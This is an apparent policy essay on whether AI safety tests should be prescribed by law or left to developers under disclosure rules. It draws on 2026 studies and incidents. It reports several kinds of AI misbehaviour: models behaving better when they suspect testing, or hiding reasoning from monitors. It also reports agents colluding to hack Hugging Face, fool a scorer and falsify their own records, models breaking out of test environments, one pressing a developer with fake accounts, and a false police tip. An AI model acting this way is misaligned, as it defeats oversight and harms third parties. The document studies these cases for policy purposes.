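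The figure does not mean that the model changed its behaviour 96 percent of the time, or even that it was sure. But there are signs that awareness can influence what models do. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind UK AISI's post, reported that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening, some faster than expected.

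A model's awareness that it is being tested may also be hard to detect. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests by UK AISI in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but mentioned its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The previous model identified fewer tests and mentioned its awareness more often.

The best evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects results comes from experiments that change that awareness. In 2025, researchers edited an OpenAI model's written reasoning to remove the awareness, and the share of cases in which the model acted covertly rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*. When they added awareness, the share fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. The model apparently behaved better partly because it thought it was being tested.

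A smaller experiment in November 2026 produced a similar result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one test saying that the test was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice ran the study quickly, on a single, deliberately chosen test, and called the work very tentative.

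*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted them in opposite directions.

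This matters for prescription because a law that sets out a test also reveals what the test is for. Models learn from public text, which could include the law, the official guidance and years of discussion about both. A model might then recognise both that it was being tested and what the testers wanted to find out. A developer's unpublished test would at least avoid this problem.

But evaluation awareness also affects the tests that developers choose for themselves. Hsu and Arnesen studied OpenAI's own tests. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded that awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists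 as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A government that replaced prescribed tests with a disclosure rule would still receive results from models that may have noticed they were being tested.

When a model may know it is being tested, good results are harder to interpret than bad ones. During a UK AISI hacking test in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or the models knowing they were being evaluated.

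Bad behaviour is easier to use as evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but that its justifications were invalid. They also found that it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model believes it is in a simulation.

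More realistic tests would make clean results easier to trust. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) suggests using real conversations because prompts written for a test can be narrow or easy for a model to recognise as a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests to measure known risks, alongside adversarial audits and monitoring during training and use. Monitoring a model in use is similar to measuring a car's emissions on the road. A rule could require some of these measures without specifying any test questions, although monitoring in use would find a problem only after people had started using the model.

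### The minimum can become the maximum

A company has a limited number of skilled testers. If a law requires them to spend three months on prescribed tasks, they may have no time left to try unusual ideas of their own. Lawyers may also discourage extra tests. A company that has met the official standard can tell a court that it did what the government asked, but an extra test might produce an alarming result that it would have to explain. Schuett and colleagues call the resulting attitude "box-ticking".

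No regulator or researcher appears to have measured whether compulsory AI tests displace other testing. China would be an obvious place to study this, but companies there do not have to publish their assessments or disclose which tests they decided not to run. The evidence therefore has to come from other fields, and it is mixed.

Evidence from British family doctors gives the argument some support. In 2004 the government began paying them for meeting detailed targets, such as checking the blood pressure of patients with certain illnesses. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) found that care covered by the targets at first improved faster than its earlier trend. Care without targets later fell somewhat below its earlier trend. The effect was small, and the doctors were responding to money instead of a legal duty, but they seem to have shifted attention towards what the government measured.

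American schools responded similarly after a 2002 law required annual tests in reading and mathematics. In a survey by the Center on Education Policy, a research organisation, 62 percent of school districts said they had increased the time for these subjects in elementary schools. About 44 percent had also taken time from other subjects or activities, such as science, art and breaks.

Companies sometimes do more than a rule requires. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, found that many American pulp and paper mills discharged far less pollution than their permits allowed. When regulators fined other mills, even these cleaner ones reduced their discharges further. One likely reason is that a mill can't control its pollution exactly, so it leaves a margin to avoid breaking the limit by accident.

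The same reasoning suggests that AI rules are most likely to turn a minimum into a maximum when a company can be certain of doing exactly what they require. A Chinese developer whose model gives safe answers exactly 90 percent of the time would fail a random sample of 1,000 questions nearly half the time. To pass 99 percent of the time, it needs a true rate of about 92 percent, so it has a reason to do slightly better than the rule requires. A company required to test for 12 weeks needs no such margin, because it can stop on the last day and be certain that it has complied.

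Rules about effort are therefore harder to game, but companies may be more likely to treat the minimum as all they need to do. How much this matters depends on what they would have done otherwise. If a developer would have tested for two weeks, a 12-week minimum is a large improvement even if no company ever exceeds it. But a developer that would have spent 20 weeks on its own methods could end up testing less thoroughly, particularly if the prescribed tests are worse than the ones they replace.

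Legislators can reduce the loss by prescribing a small core of tests, quick enough to leave testers time for other work, and leaving the rest open. They could also require testers to spend part of their time testing without set tasks, much as the European rules allow one invented scenario. An official could check that the testers spent those hours and had the right skills and access, but would find it much harder to check whether they had tried anything new.

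## What goes wrong when developers choose their own tests?

A prescribed minimum may hold back a developer that would have tested harder without it. It helps most when a developer would otherwise have tested badly, counted its results in a flattering way or not looked for problems at all. Supporters of prescription argue that developers who choose their own tests have reasons to do all three, and that requiring them to publish the results can make some of these failings worse.

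### Two scores for the same model

Suppose two developers have identical models, and each attempt to get dangerous hacking advice from either model has a 5 percent chance of success. One developer tries each forbidden request once and reports an attack success rate of 5 percent. The other makes ten independent attempts at each request and counts a success if any of them works. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so this developer reports a success rate of about 40 percent. A customer who compared the two reports would think the second model was eight times as dangerous.

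Both developers reported their results honestly, since one attempt fairly represents a casual user and ten represent a persistent one. If the second developer discloses that it made ten attempts, a reader can try to convert one figure into the other, but the result depends on how the model's weaknesses are spread across the targets.

| How often an attempt succeeds | Rate for single attempts | Targets reached within ten attempts |
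|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time on every target | 5% | 40% |
| 10% of the time on half the targets, never on the rest | 5% | 33% |
| Always on one target in 20, never on the rest | 5% | 5% |

So the number of attempts is not enough to make two reports comparable. A reader would also need the results for each target.

Researchers make this mistake in published studies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a study that reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own attack and 31 percent for a rival method. The study used the best of 392 responses for its own attack but only a single response for the rival. In 392 tries, a request that works 1 percent of the time will succeed at least once about 98 percent of the time. The paper also reports a test that sent one model the plain requests from another study 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and succeeded on 83 percent of the targets.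 The best jailbreak in that other study had scored 88 percent on the same model, though the scoring was slightly different.

They set two conditions for a fair comparison. Both rates must estimate the same quantity, with the same kind of attacker, targets, number of attempts and definition of success. Each test must also measure that quantity accurately. A test's targets can make it inaccurate. For example, one published set of 160 "harmful" requests included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any sensible policy.

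Scoring errors can also distort a comparison. If *α* is the true success rate, the average reported rate is (share of real successes the scorer catches × *α*) + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes × (1 − *α*)). In one example from the paper, half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and the scorer is right 80 percent of the time on each. But because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, the reported success rate is 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other.

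Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much the scorer matters in practice. They gave the same 1,040 responses, half from each of two models, to eight scorers that earlier researchers had used. For one of the models, the success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent depending on the scorer. A human reader found little difference between the models, but one scorer rated the first model as more vulnerable and another rated the second as more vulnerable. (The first of these gaps could easily have been chance.)

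Some of the disagreement was about what counts as harm. When a model answered a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, a scorer that checks only for refusals counted the answer as a successful attack. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm.

Even the instructions to the testers can change the score. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote five real sets of instructions in 45 ways and gave them to an AI attacker targeting five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included worked examples, compared with 14.4 percent when they did not. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model (1.31).

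More precise test instructions sometimes led to fewer successful attacks. Against one well-guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9 percent of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only 5.3 percent when they named a specific act, such as making a particular poison. The model apparently detected and refused the explicit requests. A developer that wanted a low attack success rate could therefore get one by writing very specific instructions, which would look like good practice. These results came from simulations, though, and the statistical model fitted to them accounted for only about a tenth of the variation.

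Comparisons can still reveal large differences when measurement is poor. One attack method came out far more effective than another under all eight of Wan and colleagues' scorers. A developer that red-teams only to find and fix flaws doesn't need a comparable score. The lack of comparable scores is a serious problem when a regulator or a customer wants to rank models, or when a developer claims that its new model is safer than its old one.

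Chinese companies write their own test questions, so two companies that both score 95 percent may have passed tests of very different difficulty. A government could make the scores comparable by prescribing the test, but it would have to fix nearly everything, including the targets, the attempts and the scorer, and the scores would be comparable only until the test went out of date. Better reporting is a less drastic remedy, if the reports contain enough detail.

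### A written test and a laboratory can disagree

Developers often measure biological risk with written questions, because these are cheap and quick to score. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the Beam model's results on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that go wrong. The developer left out 172 of the 279 questions because they required images. On the remaining questions, human experts had scored 21.1 percent, and Beam was among the highest-scoring models. The developer stated that the test measures virology knowledge, not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

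That caution is sensible because knowing the answer on paper is different from getting cells to survive in a dish. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested the practical skill directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory over eight weeks. The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading AI models from mid-2025 with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

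The models made no significant difference to the study's main measure, whether people completed all three core tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

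The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (slightly less likely with AI) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. The result may not hold for today's models, which are much more capable.

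AI helped novices far more with biology problems on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of these problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

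A developer could therefore test a model alone on written questions and find expert-level knowledge, test novices on computer-based tasks and find that the model helps them a lot, or test novices in a laboratory and find that it helps them little. All of these results could be correct, since each test measures something different. If a disclosure rule doesn't specify the test, the developer decides what to measure. It might choose the written test because it is cheap and then play down a high score as mere knowledge. Or it might pay for a small laboratory trial, find no significant difference and present that as proof of safety.

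A government could stop this by requiring one of the tests, or all of them. But an official who had required only the written test would have learned little about laboratory skill, and one who had required only the laboratory trial would have waited months for an uncertain answer about models that were already old. This contrast is a better argument for using more than one method than for letting the government pick a single one.

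### What developers did when nobody set the rules

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the best early survey of actual practice, examined six exercises: one each on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and DeepMind's Gopher, two on versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the public event at DEF CON. It also reviewed 104 research papers. The sample of exercises is small and includes only those that someone had chosen to make public, so it probably makes the industry's practice look better than it is.

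A review of six red-teaming cases found no common standard for what to report. Examples of the harmful behaviour were public in only three, and none of the developers gave the full cost. Testers recruited from the public had about 30 to 50 minutes for each task. Some kept returning to the same kinds of harm because these were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Two reports mentioned six or seven months of red-teaming before release.

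All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers can often fix a flaw instead, but they gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders often could not tell whether the fixes had worked. The survey also raises the concern that an internal team might never recommend blocking a release because of its conflict of interest, while outside testers who would recommend it usually lack the power to block it.

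Developers who choose their own tests do find problems. In every case in the survey, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Some of this has changed. State laws now require summaries of certain tests, and at least one developer has held back a model because of what it found: in April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview after the model identified serious weaknesses in widely used software. There is also far more testing to study. Feffer and colleagues' November 2026 review covered 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated.

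Reporting has improved less. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers published their full instructions, while others mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. Testing may also still be too narrow. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticized red-teaming in 2025 for remaining focused on technical weaknesses in models.

### Reasons not to look

Developers recognised early that they had little to gain from publishing unfavourable test results. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic's researchers wrote that most organisations that red-team have "strong counter-incentives to share their findings". Anthropic did share its findings in this case, releasing a set of 38,961 attacks.

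Four years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still listed internal evaluation results and safety problems that arise during development as information that developers often do not disclose. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges similar secrecy about incidents during testing, which the company disputes.

One remedy is to require developers to disclose their results, but this can discourage testing. The economists Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analysed firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Customers are better off if firms must disclose whatever they know, but firms learn more when they are allowed to withhold bad results.

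Suppose, for example, that a safety test costs $1 million. There is a 70 percent chance of a clean result, which would bring in $3 million of extra business, and a 30 percent chance of a bad one, which would cost $10 million if customers heard about it. A developer that can keep a bad result private expects to gain $1.1 million from testing (0.7 × 3 − 1 = 1.1). A developer that must publish whatever it finds expects to lose $1.9 million (0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 10 − 1 = −1.9), so it will not run the test, and nobody will learn what the test would have shown.

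The example leaves out the value of finding a flaw in time to fix it, which could easily make the test worthwhile again. It also assumes that customers don't punish a developer for having no results to show. Still, the example probably provides the best argument for prescribing some testing, because a developer that is legally required to run the test as well as report the results can't protect itself by staying ignorant.

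A developer can still run a weak test and report it truthfully. In the earlier example, where each attempt succeeds 5 percent of the time, a developer that stops after ten attempts has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no successes. After 100 attempts, the chance is only 0.6 percent. A developer could also test a familiar danger that its model handles well, or use testers who know little about the subject.

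A rule that imposes duties on developers whose models have dangerous abilities makes weak testing more attractive. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI safety, noted that developers can have an incentive to understate a model's abilities to meet regulatory standards. Prescribing the test doesn't remove this incentive. If a high score on an official hacking test brings extra obligations, the developer still benefits from a low one, so someone has to check how hard the testers tried.

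No public case from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a developer cutting a safety test short to avoid a bad result. This is only mildly reassuring, since a test that ended early would leave little for an outsider to find. The evidence on incentives is mostly theoretical, and it is stronger for incentives to withhold findings than for incentives to avoid learning them.

### What happened with drug trials

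Medicine has much better evidence on selective reporting because researchers can compare what doctors read in medical journals with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To get a new drug approved, a company must give the FDA the results of all its relevant trials, including failures.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* followed 105 trials of antidepressants, of which the FDA considered 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials were published, but only 25 of the others were. Ten of those 25 were presented as positive, because the published versions left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main outcome with a secondary one. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 62 successes out of 77, or 81 percent, while the FDA considered only half of the 105 trials positive.

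This made the drugs look better than they were. The benefit of older antidepressants was 32 percent larger in the published trials than in all the trials submitted to the FDA, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*.

Reporting later improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2002 with those approved between 2008 and 2013. The share of negative trials reported in line with the FDA's conclusion rose from 11 to 47 percent, and the exaggeration of the drugs' benefit fell by about half. These figures are rough because the newer group had only 15 negative trials.

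Congress had strengthened the rules between the two periods with a 2007 law that required companies and researchers to post the results of many trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. This requirement is similar to an AI disclosure rule. It does not regulate how trials are designed or conducted, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out, although other FDA rules do.

In some areas, companies complied almost perfectly with the law. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials* examined trials that supported FDA approval of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Companies had posted results for 10 percent of the trials that predated the law's requirements and for all 41 trials that the law covered.

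Compliance across all trials is much worse. The FDA (2026) found that 29.6 percent of studies very likely subject to the reporting duty and past their deadline had no posted results. In March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Results are often late even for approved drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) looked at 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average time to posting exceeded the legal limit of one year.

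Weak enforcement is a likely reason. The FDA can fine violators up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. But between 2013 and this spring, it sent 232 preliminary warnings and only eight formal notices, and imposed no fines, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. It sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial*).

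Companies did better when the FDA had asked for a specific study. RAPS's *Study* describes research on follow-up studies that the FDA required, or that companies promised, when a drug was approved. Companies completed them for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published the vast majority of the results. A regulator that has asked for a particular study knows when it is missing. This modestly supports prescribing tests, although the FDA's power over approvals may matter as much as its choice of study.

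AI regulators are in a weaker position than the FDA. No agency holds a complete set of developers' test results, so nobody could repeat the antidepressant comparison for AI models.

AI developers also have less reason to test carefully than a drug company trying to show that its drug works. The company has a reason to run a careful trial because a sloppy one will often miss a real benefit, but a developer trying to show that its model is harmless may be better off with a sloppy test, which will often miss a real danger. Drug companies have a similar incentive when they look for side effects, since finding nothing is convenient for them too.

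### Would developers test well anyway?

Defenders of disclosure reply that developers have their own reasons to test honestly. The simplest is that a company that conceals a danger may lose its customers' trust when the danger comes to light. This incentive is strongest for flaws that many users will run into, and weaker for a rare danger that may never surface or that outsiders could not trace to a test the company failed to run. Drug companies have reputations to protect too, and many still left their negative trials unpublished.

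Alarming test results can sometimes be good publicity for a developer. When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find serious software flaws, it was also announcing a very capable model, and OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A developer has no such reason to publicize findings that its model deceives its overseers or that its safeguards are easy to break.

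Another difficulty is that rivals also read the announcement. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, built a mathematical model of a laboratory that has found evidence of danger. If it issues a warning, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead has more to lose from this, so it warns less often.

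In Ding's model, a laboratory warns if the benefit exceeds the cost of preparing the report plus the expected loss from its rival's response. Suppose the benefit is worth 4, the reporting cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. If a less advanced laboratory would lose 2 when its rival speeds up, it warns when its reporting cost is below 3, which is 25 percent of the time. If a leading laboratory would lose 6, it warns only when its reporting cost is below 1, or about 8 percent of the time. The public would then receive the fewest warnings from the laboratories whose models are probably the most dangerous.

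This argument is theoretical, and Ding acknowledges that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. The model also supports voluntary warnings in one case. If a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings reduce that risk overall, even though they sometimes provoke a rival.

Liability could give developers a stronger reason to look for risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in an earlier version of their paper, found that its effect depends on the legal standard. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation care less about the risk, so the firm has no reason to hide it. Compulsory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect. Under negligence, where the firm pays only if it was careless, a duty to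 disclose can still discourage testing.

Strict liability would help less with the worst AI risks. The victims of a biological attack might have no connection with the developer. The damage could also exceed everything the company owns, and a company that can't pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent it.

Fear of being held responsible in a lawsuit can also give companies a reason to suppress records of dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that they will tend to do so unless they have a duty to document those dangers. If companies must keep records that courts and the public can examine, the same fear should push them towards better safety practices, because their bad decisions would be documented. A rule would therefore have to require documentation, but it could still let companies choose their tests.

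Developers also have a commercial interest in finding flaws, so they don't test only because governments make them. Businesses don't want to buy a product that leaks their data or insults their customers. Bullwinkel and colleagues reported in January 2025 that Microsoft had red-teamed more than 100 of its products. But the commercial interest is strongest for harms that fall on the developer's customers. A business will complain if its chatbot invents refund policies, and probably won't notice if the chatbot gives good advice on attacking a hospital. An interest in finding flaws also gives a company no reason to tell the public about them.

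Outside testers could correct for all this, and people inside the industry seem to agree. In an expert survey cited in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 98 percent of respondents agreed at least somewhat that laboratories building very advanced AI should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. But outsiders usually need the developer's permission. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), the terms of service of many well-known AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and developers have told some researchers to redact parts of their findings.

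Feffer and colleagues ran into the same obstacle in 2026. They had authorised access to one company's models, but several other companies did not reply when asked for permission to attack their closed models. The researchers left those models out, and their main results come from five models whose licences allow anyone to attack them.

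## Can disclosure reveal risks that no rule has listed?

Supporters of disclosure believe it works better than prescribed tests for dangers that nobody, including the officials who write the rules, has thought of yet. A prescribed test covers the dangers on its list, while developers who choose their own tests sometimes find others. If they must report whatever they find, the government can learn of a new danger before any rule names it.

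Suppose an official requires a developer to report how often novices get into a practice network with a model's help. During the test, someone notices the model also searching for the file that holds the scores. The official form has no box for this, but under a broad duty to report findings, the developer would have to disclose it.

A disclosure rule makes the government safer from unlisted risks only if four conditions are met. Someone has to look at what the model did as well as at its score, and they have to record any odd behaviour. The developer has to report that behaviour soon enough for the report to be useful. Whoever receives the report then has to understand it and act on it.

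### Three developers or one common test

Suppose all the leading AI models share a new kind of danger, and three developers each test in their own way. Each has an independent 30 percent chance of finding the danger. The chance that all three miss it is 0.7³, or about 34 percent, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 66 percent. If the developers report what they find, each one's chance of learning about the danger therefore rises from 30 percent to about 66 percent.

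Now suppose the government makes all three use a single, better method, which has a 40 percent chance of revealing the danger. The government always sees the results, but if the method misses the danger in one company's model, it also misses the danger in the others. The government therefore learns of the danger 40 percent of the time.

The developers' advantage disappears if they report too little of what they find. If each reports only half, its chance of both finding and reporting the danger falls to 15 percent, and the chance that at least one of the three does so is 39 percent (1 − 0.85³). The developers need to report about 52 percent of their findings to match the common test.

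| Assumption | Chance that the government learns of the danger |
|---|---|
| Three independent methods, everything reported | 66% |
| Three independent methods, half reported | 39% |
| Three independent methods, a third reported | 27% |
| Three identical methods with a 30% chance, everything reported | 30% |
| One common method with a 40% chance, always reported | 40% |
| The common method plus three independent ones, with half of the developers' own findings reported | 63% |

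A reporting rate of one third is plausible. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only about a third of its incidents during testing. The comparison is rough, because several incidents may be examples of the same danger, and disclosing one of them might be enough to reveal it.

Developers' methods are also not fully independent, because the companies read the same research and sometimes hire the same outside testers. If their methods were identical, all three would find the danger or none would, and the 66 percent would fall to 30 percent, which is worse than the common test's result. If the methods were identical in half of all cases and independent in the other half, the figure would be 48 percent.

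The last row of the table is probably the most useful for a legislator, because a government can require a common test and still ask for other findings. With full reporting, that combination would reach 79 percent if the common test and the developers' own tests don't tend to miss the same things.

All these percentages are invented, and 40 percent may be too high for a common test that nobody designed to detect the new danger. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would take up officials' time. It assumes that officials understand every report they receive and that developers find dangers by looking for them, though discoveries in 2026 were often less orderly.

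### Mythos Preview and the June order

Anthropic learned from its own tests how good its Claude Mythos Preview model was at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the general-purpose model as "strikingly capable" at computer security. Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company attributed this to the model's general ability to understand and modify complex software.

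*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers ran an open-ended search, asking the model to look for new flaws. They were most concerned that it could turn flaws into working tools and combine these into complete attacks. A standard benchmark such as Cybench would probably have shown much less, because Anthropic's models had already nearly solved it.

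But President Biden's executive order and the EU's Code of Practice had both already named hacking as a risk. The new information was how far AI's hacking ability had advanced. No rule appears to have required Anthropic to search real software for new flaws or to announce its findings, as it did on April 7. The company also published a 244-page system card, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes was its first for a model it was not selling.

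The White House reacted quickly. Ten days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House chief of staff planned to meet Anthropic's chief executive about the model. On May 6, economic adviser Kevin Hassett said officials were studying a possible order that would require companies to prove risky models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) described the plan as a vetting system for models like Mythos. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

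Mythos is probably the reason the administration issued an order at all. The administration had been trying to minimise AI regulation, and NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* reports that more powerful models had alarmed officials enough to change their minds. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) says Mythos partly inspired an earlier draft, which Trump abandoned in May. These are journalists' accounts, but Hassett's remark and the timing support them. The administration might have acted even without Mythos once another company's model could do what Mythos can.

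Mythos explains much less about the order's contents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought a top cyber official was moving too slowly, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). On May 21, Trump called off a planned signing because he did not want to weaken America's lead over China. Fortune (2026) presented this as a victory for the technology industry. The final order gave the government less time with each model than the draft had.

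CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* also questioned whether the right officials would be in charge. The order made the Treasury responsible for a new clearinghouse for software flaws and gave only consulting roles to agencies with much of the government's cyber expertise. Anthropic's disclosure led to some government action, but that action was voluntary and dealt only with cyber abilities, so officials would have to start again if a later disclosure revealed a different danger.

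### A hacking test that became an attack

In July, a routine test of a listed danger exposed behaviour that no rule had listed. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains how the attack developed.

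Each agent was supposed to work alone to exploit a flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had mistakenly given many of them impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to cheat and noticed signs of other agents in a software store they all used. One agent set up a message board there. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

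They soon began dividing up the work. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that were running out of time and had them try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but help the group. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The agents also studied how to falsify records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained successful falsifications, all small. That is a bad sign for disclosure rules, because a developer can report only what its records show.

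A rule that required ExploitGym results would have produced a score and perhaps a note that some tasks were faulty. California concluded that its incident rules did not cover the break-in. The investigators published their findings on August 26, which was 44 days after the end of the period they studied.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and their report is much more detailed than any summary that California's law requires. But OpenAI also limited the investigation, which did not cover the agents' later break-in to the company's own systems, and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

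Other developers learned from what happened. On July 30, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that some of its own models had broken into real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic also built a tool that blocks agents as they try to escape a test, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

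Anthropic then based new tests on its own incidents and other companies' disclosures, including parts of the Hugging Face attack. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. By September, Anthropic's pre-release tests covered behaviour that the company had not thought to test for at the start of the summer. This is good evidence that disclosure can lead to unlisted dangers being added to a list, although in this case the list was made by a company.

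The incidents also weaken the first step of the argument. ExploitGym has set tasks and an automatic score, so it is the kind of test a government might prescribe. Anthropic's incidents also happened in ordinary hacking exercises. In both cases, mistakes in the set-up revealed the danger, and people used the detailed records to work out what had happened. A prescribed test can therefore reveal an unlisted risk if somebody reads the records as well as the score.

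### Two months to notice a false police tip

Anthropic wrote a list of forbidden actions for one automated test, but the list had a gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. On July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

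The police could not have discovered this alone, because only Anthropic could connect the tip with a test. The police website's records also marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). It told the police on October 7 or 8 (accounts differ) and the public on October 9. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

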